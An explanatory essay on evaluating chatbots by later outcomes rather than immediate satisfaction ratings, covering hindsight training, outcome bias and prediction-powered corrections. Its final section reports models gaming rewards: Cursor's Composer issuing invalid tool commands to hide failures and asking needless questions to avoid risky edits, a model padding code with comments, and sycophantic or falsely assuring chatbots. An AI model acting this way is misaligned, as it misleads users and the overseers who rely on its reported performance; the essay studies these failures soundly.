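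Suppose a visit is worth 1 if the museum is open and −1 if it is closed. One chatbot says that it is open, and the traveller becomes 95% sure. Another says that it couldn't confirm the opening hours, so the traveller instead goes to a castle that is certainly open and worth 0.5. The separate model gives the museum only a 10% chance of being open.

| Answer (illustration) | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
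|---|---|---|
| "The museum is open" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |
| "I couldn't confirm the hours" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on foresight value favours the false assurance, and training on hindsight value favours the admission.

Liang and colleagues claim that this works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't make the simulator's errors any larger by choosing its words. That is true of the wording, but the chatbot also chooses what to recommend. If the museum is open in the simulator but closed in reality, a chatbot that sends everyone there will score well in training but give real visitors to Lisbon bad advice.

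The formal result in the paper is narrower than the argument. It concerns a rater who sees the first *N* steps of what follows a conversation and then says which of two courses of events was better. Let Δ*R* be the true difference in value between them. The probability that the rater prefers the first lies between

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R - \varepsilon)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

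Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, β measures how consistently the rater picks the better option, and *r* is the benefit at each step. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. If benefits run from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error ε is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. A rater who watches for long enough will therefore choose almost as if they had seen every step.

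The theorem assumes that the benefit at each step has a limit, that the distant future matters little, and that raters' judgments of what they have seen are correct apart from random noise. Psychologists have good reason to question the last assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how accurate a simulated future is.

### Training with simulated results

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, each round of data collection went as follows:

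1. **Conversation.** A program drew up three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot saw the full list. A simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask about it.
2. **Choice.** The customer bought one of the three products or nothing.
3. **Simulated result.** The customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement.
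4. **Rating.** The customer compared the service of two shops and picked the better one.

Ordinary training skipped the third step. The researchers then trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons.

They also measured utility directly. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid \$1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost \$1,438 would score 0.77.

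The table shows the results for one of the chatbots, Llama 2 7B, with simulated customers. The satisfaction scores have been converted back to the usual scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 4.94 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 3.98 | 0.12 |

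Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction and mostly bad purchases. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction but made the purchases better on average, and a weaker simulator did nearly as well as a strong one. However, the simulator's task was easy, since it only had to report whether a listed product had a certain feature. Simulating a holiday or a career change would be much harder.

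The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On question-answering items from HaluEval, where a model has to say whether an answer contains invented information, Llama 3 8B was right 57% of the time before this training. Training on immediate ratings lowered its accuracy to 50%, while hindsight training left it almost unchanged at 58%.

### What shoppers thought afterwards

All of those customers were language models. To see how people would react, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B, trained directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

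Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
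|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings showed no real difference between the two chatbots, even though one of them led most of its buyers to a product they wanted to return.

The study avoids several problems of the re-ratings that Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected with BITE. Everyone gave two ratings, so selection by first score can't explain the fall. The hindsight-trained chatbot also serves as a comparison group. Its users answered the same question twice and their average hardly moved, so asking again doesn't lower ratings by itself. Their immediate ratings were about right, though those for the other chatbot were far too high.

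Among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to get better results (p = 0.0005). The researchers found no significant link among users of the other chatbot (p = 0.47). Training a chatbot to please its raters may therefore make their ratings less informative, though with a sample of about 100 people, the study could have missed a weak link.

The differences in hindsight ratings and utility have p-values below one in a million. These overstate the evidence because the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people who asked the same chatbot the same question in the same scenario read the same reply. One false claim could mislead up to ten people. The study also has only ten scenarios, though Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training did consistently better across them.

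Non-buyers learned nothing new before their second rating, so the average fall of 1.09 points probably understates the change among buyers. If a fifth of the participants bought nothing and kept their first rating, the buyers' ratings would have fallen by 1.09/0.8, or about 1.4 points, on average. More seriously, someone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable television would never find out. The utility measure doesn't capture this error either, because buying nothing scores 0 whether or not a suitable product was available.

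Buyers could also be satisfied with bad advice. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for \$950 as the only suitable model, although another with adjustable racks cost \$770. The customer would find that the racks adjust and have no reason to complain, because seeing the result of one choice doesn't reveal what the alternatives would have been like.

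In the published examples, false statements about the products misled customers, rather than smoother prose. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a \$1,010 set and said it had 8K, though the product list didn't specify its resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the \$1,438 set, which did have 8K. Both wrote in the same helpful shop-assistant style. The experiment therefore supports the claim that immediate ratings can be too high and that showing raters the results can correct them, but not the claim that fluency is the cause.

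It is also less clear how well the simulated customers represent real ones. In a separate check, Llama 3.1 70B preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, though that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The people are described as choosing a shop after the conversations and their own decision, without seeing the outcome, so the check supports using the model to judge immediate satisfaction more than to judge in hindsight.

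Participants in the main study spent none of their own money, and the "result" was a message about a product they would never receive. The study therefore tested the effect of information about a product, rather than experience with it. A real buyer might forgive a missing feature after a month of enjoying the television, or discover a fault that no list mentions.

### Good advice that ends badly

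Luck played almost no part in the shopping study. The chatbot could check the list to see whether a television had 8K resolution, so if a product failed the requirement, the advice had usually been wrong. Most advice has a less certain outcome, and a rater who sees only the result may blame the adviser for bad luck.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its outcome. In their first experiment, 20 students rated a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the decision and the odds were the same in both cases.

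Another experiment ruled out hidden information. Forty students rated, from −30 to 30, the thinking of a man who chose an 80% chance of \$300 over a certain \$200. They knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the outcome and that he had no other relevant information.

| What happened | Average rating of the decision |
|---|---|
| He gambled and won \$300 | 7.5 |
| He gambled and won nothing | −6.5 |
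| He took the \$200 and would have won \$300 | 9.3 |
| He took the \$200 and would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The gamble was worth \$240 on average, so it was a reasonable choice for anyone who could accept the risk. People judged the man's decision to take it favorably when he won and unfavorably when he lost. Even when he declined the gamble, its result affected how wise he seemed.

Outcome bias also affects whom people trust with later decisions. In their last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for them. In one version, the classmate drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where red won, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. But 13 of 29 students became more willing to trust a classmate who switched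 after winning, compared with only 3 of 29 for one who switched after losing.

These were small groups of students, but the main finding has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation experiment with 692 people online. The original participants had judged both endings, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The new study showed each person only one ending, which is also how a chatbot user experiences advice. Decisions with a good ending scored between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher than those with a bad one, a large effect. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

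Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller in Lisbon that Saturday has an 80% chance of staying dry, and recommends a boat trip over a museum. The traveller would rate the boat trip 5 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one, and the museum 3 in any weather. The recommendation is sound because the trip's average rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, compared with 3 for the museum. If it rains, the traveller will rate the trip 1, but an immediate rating of 4 would have been closer to what the advice deserved.

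If the chatbot learns from such ratings, one traveller in five will teach it that recommending the boat was a mistake.

Raters can sometimes reasonably consider results. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Chatbot users are often in that position. The traveller can't see whether the chatbot got the 80% from a weather service or made it up, and rain makes it somewhat more likely that the figure was made up.

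A bad result is weaker evidence of bad advice when good advice often fails too. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's recommendations contain a serious mistake and 90% of those end badly.

| Sound advice ends badly (illustration) | Bad results that follow a mistake |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 5% of the time | 82% |
| 20% of the time | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 31% |

The shopping study belongs near the top of this table, where a rater can safely blame the chatbot for a bad result. Nearly half of the bad results follow sound advice at 20%, the figure for the boat trip. Hindsight ratings of stock tips or job applications would often belong further down.

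### Results that seem foreseeable

Baron and Hershey told people the odds, but raters outside an experiment have to estimate them. Hindsight bias can distort those estimates and so add to outcome bias. For example, a traveller who finds a museum closed because a pipe burst that morning may feel that the chatbot should have foreseen it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the standard experiment. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four had false information.

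In one version, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all events and outcomes, learning that something had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

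Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The effect was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, it was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than 10.8. Asking chatbot users on a form to "rate the advice, not the result" is much the same request.

Later attempts to repeat the second of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures for the paper. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021, a different paper from the study of Arena votes) tested 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled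 all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. These experiments also used historical events and clinical cases that had no consequences for the participants. The size of hindsight bias in ratings of chatbots is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for outcome bias is firmer.

### Separating advice from luck

Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of bad luck. If 100 travellers take the boat on different Saturdays, about 80 will rate it 5 and 20 will rate it 1, so the average will be close to the 4.2 that the advice deserves. Simulation makes this easier because a computer can draw the weather a hundred times for the same advice, while a traveller spends only one Saturday in Lisbon. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over possible results.

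Averaging works only when the luck differs from case to case. A hundred travellers who take the boat on the same wet Saturday will all give low ratings. Averaging also takes a lot of data. A company would need about 1,100 results per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that one's advice succeeds 80% of the time and the other's 75%. It could collect that many for restaurant tips, but not for advice on whether to leave a particular job.

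Averaging ratings over outcomes also doesn't remove a consistent preference. In the roulette experiment, the gamble's ratings average 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7, while those of the certain \$200 average about 10.5 over the same odds. The students seem to have favoured the safe choice whatever the outcome. That may be reasonable, but their average ratings wouldn't show which option pays more.

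Pairwise comparisons, which Liang and colleagues used for training, have a further problem because they largely ignore how much better one answer turned out than the other. Suppose travel insurance costs €50, and 5 travellers in 100 would otherwise lose €3,000. Going without costs €150 on average, so the insurance is worth buying. But 95 of the 100 travellers won't need it. If all 100 vote after their trips between a chatbot that recommended insurance and one that advised against it, the worse advice could win by 95 to 5.

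Another approach is to judge the advice by what the chatbot could have known. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing bad results from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. For the boat trip, a reviewer would look up Friday's forecast and check whether the chatbot had reported it correctly and weighed the risk sensibly. The reviewer wouldn't mark the chatbot down because it rained, but would mark it down for inventing a forecast, even if the day turned out sunny.

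Fischhoff's experiments suggest that a reviewer who knows about the rain may find this difficult, and the people in the study by Aiyer and colleagues who rejected the use of outcomes still used them. It is safer to give the advice and the forecast to someone who doesn't know the result. That person's rating would resemble an immediate one, though made with better information and more time than the traveller had. Someone also has to decide what was knowable, and if they know the outcome, they may pick the facts that now seem important, such as a warning about pipes in an old review of the museum. For a question about a career or a relationship, there may be no record to check.

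Evaluators can also replace the later rating with an objective result, as Liang and colleagues did with their utility score. This removes outcome bias, because a price or a missing feature doesn't change with the customer's mood, but the result can still depend on luck. If evaluators counted completed boat trips, they would penalise the chatbot for the rain, just as the traveller did.

An objective score can also reward bad advice. If a chatbot has no information about a dishwasher's racks, says they are adjustable and happens to be right, the purchase can get a full utility score of 1. The customer would be happy too, and only someone who checked the claim's source would know that the chatbot had made it up.

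## How can an evaluation be corrected for outcomes?

Outcomes take longer and cost more to measure than immediate ratings, so they are available for fewer cases, and they also depend partly on luck. An evaluator can measure outcomes for a small sample of cases and use them to correct the ratings of all the others. The reliability of the correction depends mostly on how the evaluator picks the sample.

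### Planning the follow-up

A company that wants to know how good its chatbot's travel plans are first has to choose which result to judge them by. It could use whether the recommended places were open, how far the trip went over budget, or whether the traveller was glad to have followed the plan. The choice matters because results can conflict, as they did for the Turkish students whose practice marks rose while their exam marks fell. The company should choose before it sees any data, so that it can't pick whichever result makes its product look best.

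Next, the company chooses at random whether to follow up on each chat when it ends, before anyone knows how the trip will go. If one conversation in twenty gets a follow-up, regardless of its first rating, the sample will differ from the rest only by chance.

Everyone should get the follow-up after the same delay, which must be long enough for the outcome to have happened. In the BITE study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, half of the second ratings came within 48 hours of the first, which is too soon for most trips. Three days after the traveller's return would be better. But after a longer delay, people are more likely to forget what they asked and which parts of the answer they used. One BITE participant found it hard to reflect on a long back-and-forth discussion even with the old exchange on the screen.

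At the follow-up, the company records a second rating and, separately, an objective result, such as how many of the recommended places were closed. The rating can reflect things that no checklist covers, and the objective result helps the company tell whether a low rating was due to bad advice or to something else, such as bad weather.

The last requirement is a comparison group. The company could randomly give some travellers a plan from another chatbot or from a guidebook and follow them up in the same way. As in the trial of research ideas, a drop shared by both groups would reveal little about this chatbot in particular. The company could also ask another random group for a rating only after the trip, to check whether giving an early rating affects the later one.

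### Four ways to observe a result

| Method | Cost per case | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered follow-up | Low | About two days in BITE | Actions that leave no digital trace |
| Carrying out the output | From seconds of computing to weeks of work | As long as the task takes | How ordinary users would adapt or abandon the output |
| Randomised trial | High | Two to four weeks in the trials of advice and friendliness | Rare harms and later effects |
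| Behavioural traces | Very low | Minutes to weeks | Users' reasons, and errors they don't notice |

Following up only after an event, such as BITE's matching email, could over-represent conversations with high first ratings. A company could avoid this by choosing the conversations at random and using the event only to decide *when* to ask. Users whose trip produces no email would be asked on a fixed date.

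Testing a model's output in practice, by carrying out a research idea or running a program, gives the most direct evidence of how good it is. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) calls execution the most trustworthy way to evaluate a research idea, but a resource-intensive one. The 43 projects in the trial by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours in total. But a short program runs in seconds, so there is little excuse for rating code by its appearance.

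Behavioural traces are records of what users do anyway, such as returning a television or deleting a suggested line of code. GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and its acceptance rate counts a suggestion as a success even if the programmer deletes it a minute later. A measure of accepted *and retained* characters counts only code that stays. Both measures still count code with a bug that the programmer overlooks, because the programmer accepts and keeps it.

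### Correcting many ratings with a few outcomes

Prediction-powered inference combines many values that are easy to collect but may be wrong with a few reliable ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning model but few real measurements. They use the cases that have both to measure the predictions' average error, then subtract that error from the other predictions. The same method can correct an evaluation by treating immediate ratings as the predictions and later ratings or results as the measurements.

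The numbers in this example are invented.

| Conversations | Immediate rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 without follow-up | 4.20 | Unknown |
| 100 others with follow-up | 4.30 | 3.75 |

The ratings of the 100 conversations fell by 0.55 points on average. Because the evaluator chose these conversations at random, the other 1,000 would probably have fallen by about as much. The corrected estimate is

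$$4.20 + (3.75 - 4.30) = 3.65$$

This is a little lower than 3.75, the later average of the 100, because those conversations happened to start 0.10 points above the others.

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Suppose the immediate ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the later ratings 1.2, and the difference between a conversation's two ratings 0.8. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

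$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{1000} + \frac{0.8^2}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

The 100 follow-ups alone would have a standard error of 1.2/√100 = 0.12. Without the immediate ratings, an evaluator would need about 200 follow-ups to reach 0.085, so in this example the 1,000 immediate ratings reduce the error about as much as 100 more follow-ups would. Even a million immediate ratings would only reduce the standard error to 0.080, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 follow-ups.

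The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 3.48 to 3.82. Using only the 1,000 immediate ratings would give a much narrower interval, 4.14 to 4.26, but it would be centred on the wrong number. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, encountered this problem with scores from a language model. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals they calculated from the uncorrected scores never contained the true value.

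*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who make the same mistake when planning a study, by treating predictions as real measurements, will collect too few real measurements. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points between two chatbots, each with 1,000 immediate ratings. On the assumptions above, the evaluator needs roughly 370 follow-ups per chatbot, compared with 565 without immediate ratings. An evaluator who treated immediate ratings as equivalent to follow-ups would think no follow-ups were needed.

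For thumbs ratings, the correction comes from the cases where the thumb and the result disagree. Suppose 80% of 5,000 conversations have a thumbs-up. In 200 others, chosen at random, the evaluator checks whether the user's task succeeded. There are 44 conversations with a thumbs-up and a failed task, and 4 with a thumbs-down and a successful one. The net error is 40 in 200, or 20 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula for such yes-or-no scores, which amounts to

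$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - c^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of thumbs-up ratings, *N* the number of conversations without a follow-up, *n* the number with one, *d* the share of those *n* in which the rating and the result disagree, and *c* the size of the correction. With *d* = 0.24 and *c* = 0.20, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 results alone. If the disagreements had been 50 and 10 instead of 44 and 4, the correction would still be 20 points, but the standard error would rise to 3.6, and the results alone would give a more precise estimate.

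### When immediate ratings hardly help

Ratings on a five-point scale can make an estimate worse in the same way. The variance of the difference between the two ratings depends on their correlation, ρ:

$$0.9^2 + 1.2^2 - 2\rho \times 0.9 \times 1.2$$

The standard deviation of 0.8 in the example implies a correlation of about 0.75. If the correlation were only 0.2, the difference would have a standard deviation of 1.35, and the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 0.14, which is worse than the 0.12 from the later ratings alone. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.41. Real ratings could easily have a lower correlation, since Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between early and late scores of research ideas.

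The remedy is to give weakly related ratings less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, start from the average later rating and add only a fraction, λ, of the adjustment that the immediate ratings suggest:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average later rating, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the average immediate ratings without and with follow-up. When λ is 1, this is the ordinary correction. When λ is 0, it ignores the immediate ratings. With standard deviations $\sigma_f$ for the immediate ratings and $\sigma_y$ for the later ones, the best value is

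$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_y}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma_f}$$

| Correlation (illustration) | Best λ | Standard error at λ = 1 | Standard error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.121 | 0.111 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.138 | 0.118 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the estimate in the example becomes 3.75 + 0.24 × (4.20 − 4.30), or about 3.73. Down-weighting the immediate ratings keeps them from making the estimate worse, but 1,000 of them then reduce the standard error only from 0.120 to 0.118.

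In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate it from the same few follow-ups. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their method always improves on using the reliable cases alone, which holds when there are many of them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens when there are few. For normally distributed ratings and a practically unlimited supply of cheap ones, the method helps only if the correlation is above

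$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 100 follow-ups the threshold is about 0.10, and with 20 it is about 0.24. Choosing λ and calculating the estimate from the same cases also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, an evaluator can split the follow-ups in half, choose λ on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Splitting raises the thresholds to about 0.14 and 0.35. These figures are only a rough guide because scores from 1 to 5 aren't normally distributed.

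### People who never answer

A random sample stops being random if many people in it ignore the follow-up. In the BITE study, only 71 of the 182 conversations had both ratings, and average trust fell by 0.38 points. If that average covers all 71, the average change across all 182 also depends on the unmeasured change in the other 111.

| Assumed average change in the other 111 | Average change in all 182 |
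|---|---|
| −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0 | −0.15 |
| +0.24 | 0 |

We can't determine from the data which row is right. Participants may have no second rating because they never acted on the answer, no email matched, or they ignored the prompt. These cases need different treatment. If a traveller never used an itinerary, it has no outcome, and the evaluator has to decide whether to include it. An average over all answers and an average over the answers people acted on are both legitimate, but they measure different things.

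Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is closely related to older methods for missing data. Here the missing data are the later ratings, which most conversations lack. This doesn't bias the estimate if the evaluator decided at random which conversations to leave unrated. If users decide whether to answer, the evaluator has to estimate how likely each kind of user was to answer and give more weight to ratings from the kinds who seldom do.

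Suppose a company contacts 1,000 travellers, of whom 800 first gave a high rating and 200 a low one. Sixty percent of the high raters answer, and their scores have fallen by 0.5 on average. Twenty percent of the low raters answer, and their scores haven't changed. The plain average over the 520 answers is a fall of 0.46. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 1,000 travellers gives a fall of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

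This corrects for differences that the company can see, such as the first rating. It doesn't help if the people whose trips went badly are too annoyed to reply. The company could instead pick some of the travellers who didn't reply at random, try much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a larger payment, and use their answers to represent the rest of that group. A high response rate is possible, since about 95% of participants in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues answered two to three weeks later.

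### Attribution and privacy

A trip can go well even if the chatbot's plan was poor, because users may check the plan and change it. One BITE participant compared ChatGPT's travel recommendations with Google Maps and a hotel-points app before choosing. Another followed most of an itinerary but changed the schedule and consulted other services. If their trips went well, it was partly because of these checks. A chatbot with careful users could therefore have better outcomes than a more accurate one whose users believe everything it says.

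Random assignment solves part of this problem, because it makes the two chatbots' users equally careful on average at the start. It doesn't show which sentence of an answer caused the harm. To find that out, the evaluator has to ask the traveller at follow-up what they used. A record of the websites they visited in between can help.

Browsing records are sensitive. BITE keeps the visited domains, times and page titles on the user's own computer, and requests them only for the period between a chat and the matching email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses, and one called the research "a bit personal". Refusals also create missing data, probably most often for medical or relationship advice, where the outcome may matter most. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the museum was open can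 ask the user directly, without collecting any browsing history.

### Results that take years

Some outcomes arrive too late to help evaluate a current model. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot's career advice raises people's earnings after three years will have replaced the chatbot several times by then. It may instead use a surrogate, an early measure that substitutes for the late one, such as the number of job applications a user sends in the first month. A surrogate index combines several early measures to predict the final outcome. Researchers estimate how the early measures relate to that outcome using older data that include both, then use this relationship to make predictions for new cases.

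A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, but a well-known trial from the late 1980s found that drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. The same could happen if job applications are the surrogate for finding a better job. In the old data, people who sent more applications may have found better jobs. If a new chatbot writes 50 careless applications for each user, the number of applications will rise while employers stop replying.

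Landesberg and Narayan propose checking the prediction separately for every new system. The evaluator collects real outcomes for a small sample of the system's users and tests whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator either learns a new prediction rule or doesn't report an average outcome for that system. They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of a chatbot, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. The unhelpful version failed the check because its true scores were well below the predictions. The method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time using reliable scores for only 5% of cases, at about a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every case reliably.

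However, the experiment's "true" scores came from GPT-5's immediate judgment of each answer. The experiment therefore supports the statistical method but doesn't show that a cheap score can predict what happens to users. The check also still requires waiting for the outcome, so testing a prediction of earnings after three years takes three years.

### Why a model judge is no escape

Many developers now ask a language model instead of people to rate answers. They usually check such a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, made this comparison for several models and 34 criteria, such as fluency, completeness and logical correctness. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average correlation of 0.47 with the human scores. Detailed marking instructions improved the judges' correlations by at most about 0.04. These models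 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well agree with people more closely.

Closer agreement with human raters doesn't solve the problem. A judge that copied the first ratings in the example perfectly would also report an average of 4.20, and comparing it with the human raters would reveal no error. The judge reads the same text the traveller read, and unless it looks up the museum, it has no better way of knowing that the museum is closed.

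Murugadoss and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. For criteria about how well a text reads, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with the human scores, compared with 0.44 for the judges' ratings. Perplexity involves no instruction to assess anything, so a measure can match human ratings of writing quality fairly well just by favouring predictable text. A judge that mainly detects fluency could therefore pass validation against such ratings.

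Zhang's experiment shows how quickly a judge's scores can improve even when nobody carries out the ideas being judged. A small language model wrote research ideas, expanded a selection of them and judged the results. Before expansion, none of the ideas reached the threshold for a strong proposal. Afterwards, each run produced about 22 to 24 distinct ideas that did. The scoring guide favoured proposals that named their data, baselines and measures, so the expansion may have improved the ideas or merely added the details that raised their scores. Other models also rated the expanded ideas as better but ranked individual ones differently. Zhang says these scores are no substitute for expert review or for testing the ideas.

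A model judge is useful for producing cheap scores that evaluators then correct using outcomes. In the earlier calculation, its scores could replace the 1,000 immediate ratings, and the 100 follow-ups would correct the judge's errors as they did the travellers'.

### What developers use, and how models game it

Programming tools have moved furthest towards outcomes, because the companies that make them can see what happens to the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise for retained characters as well. It reports that its new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. In an early version of the training, the model wrote longer completions padded with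 comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

The code editor company Cursor trains its model Composer directly on how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that can produce a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Waiting times also fell by 10.3%, so speed may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions.

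Composer found two ways to improve its reward without writing better code. One was to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded cases with invalid commands, so these failures were missing from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, an edit earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so asking earns more. The model would ask a question whenever its chance of success was below half, even if the request was clear. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

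Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who want to get something done will object. This is plausible for faults that users notice, but it offers less protection against hidden bugs, particularly since Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as models work on longer tasks and users judge the finished result.

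General chatbots rarely receive data on the results of their advice. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It then said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good, and that it might let volunteers test some models earlier. These changes could catch another flattering model. But long-term satisfaction is still an opinion, and some of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs remained satisfied afterwards.

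OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a poor substitute for completed tasks, though much easier to count. Someone may come back every day because they have grown dependent on ChatGPT for company, and a user whose tax question it has answered may not return for a year.
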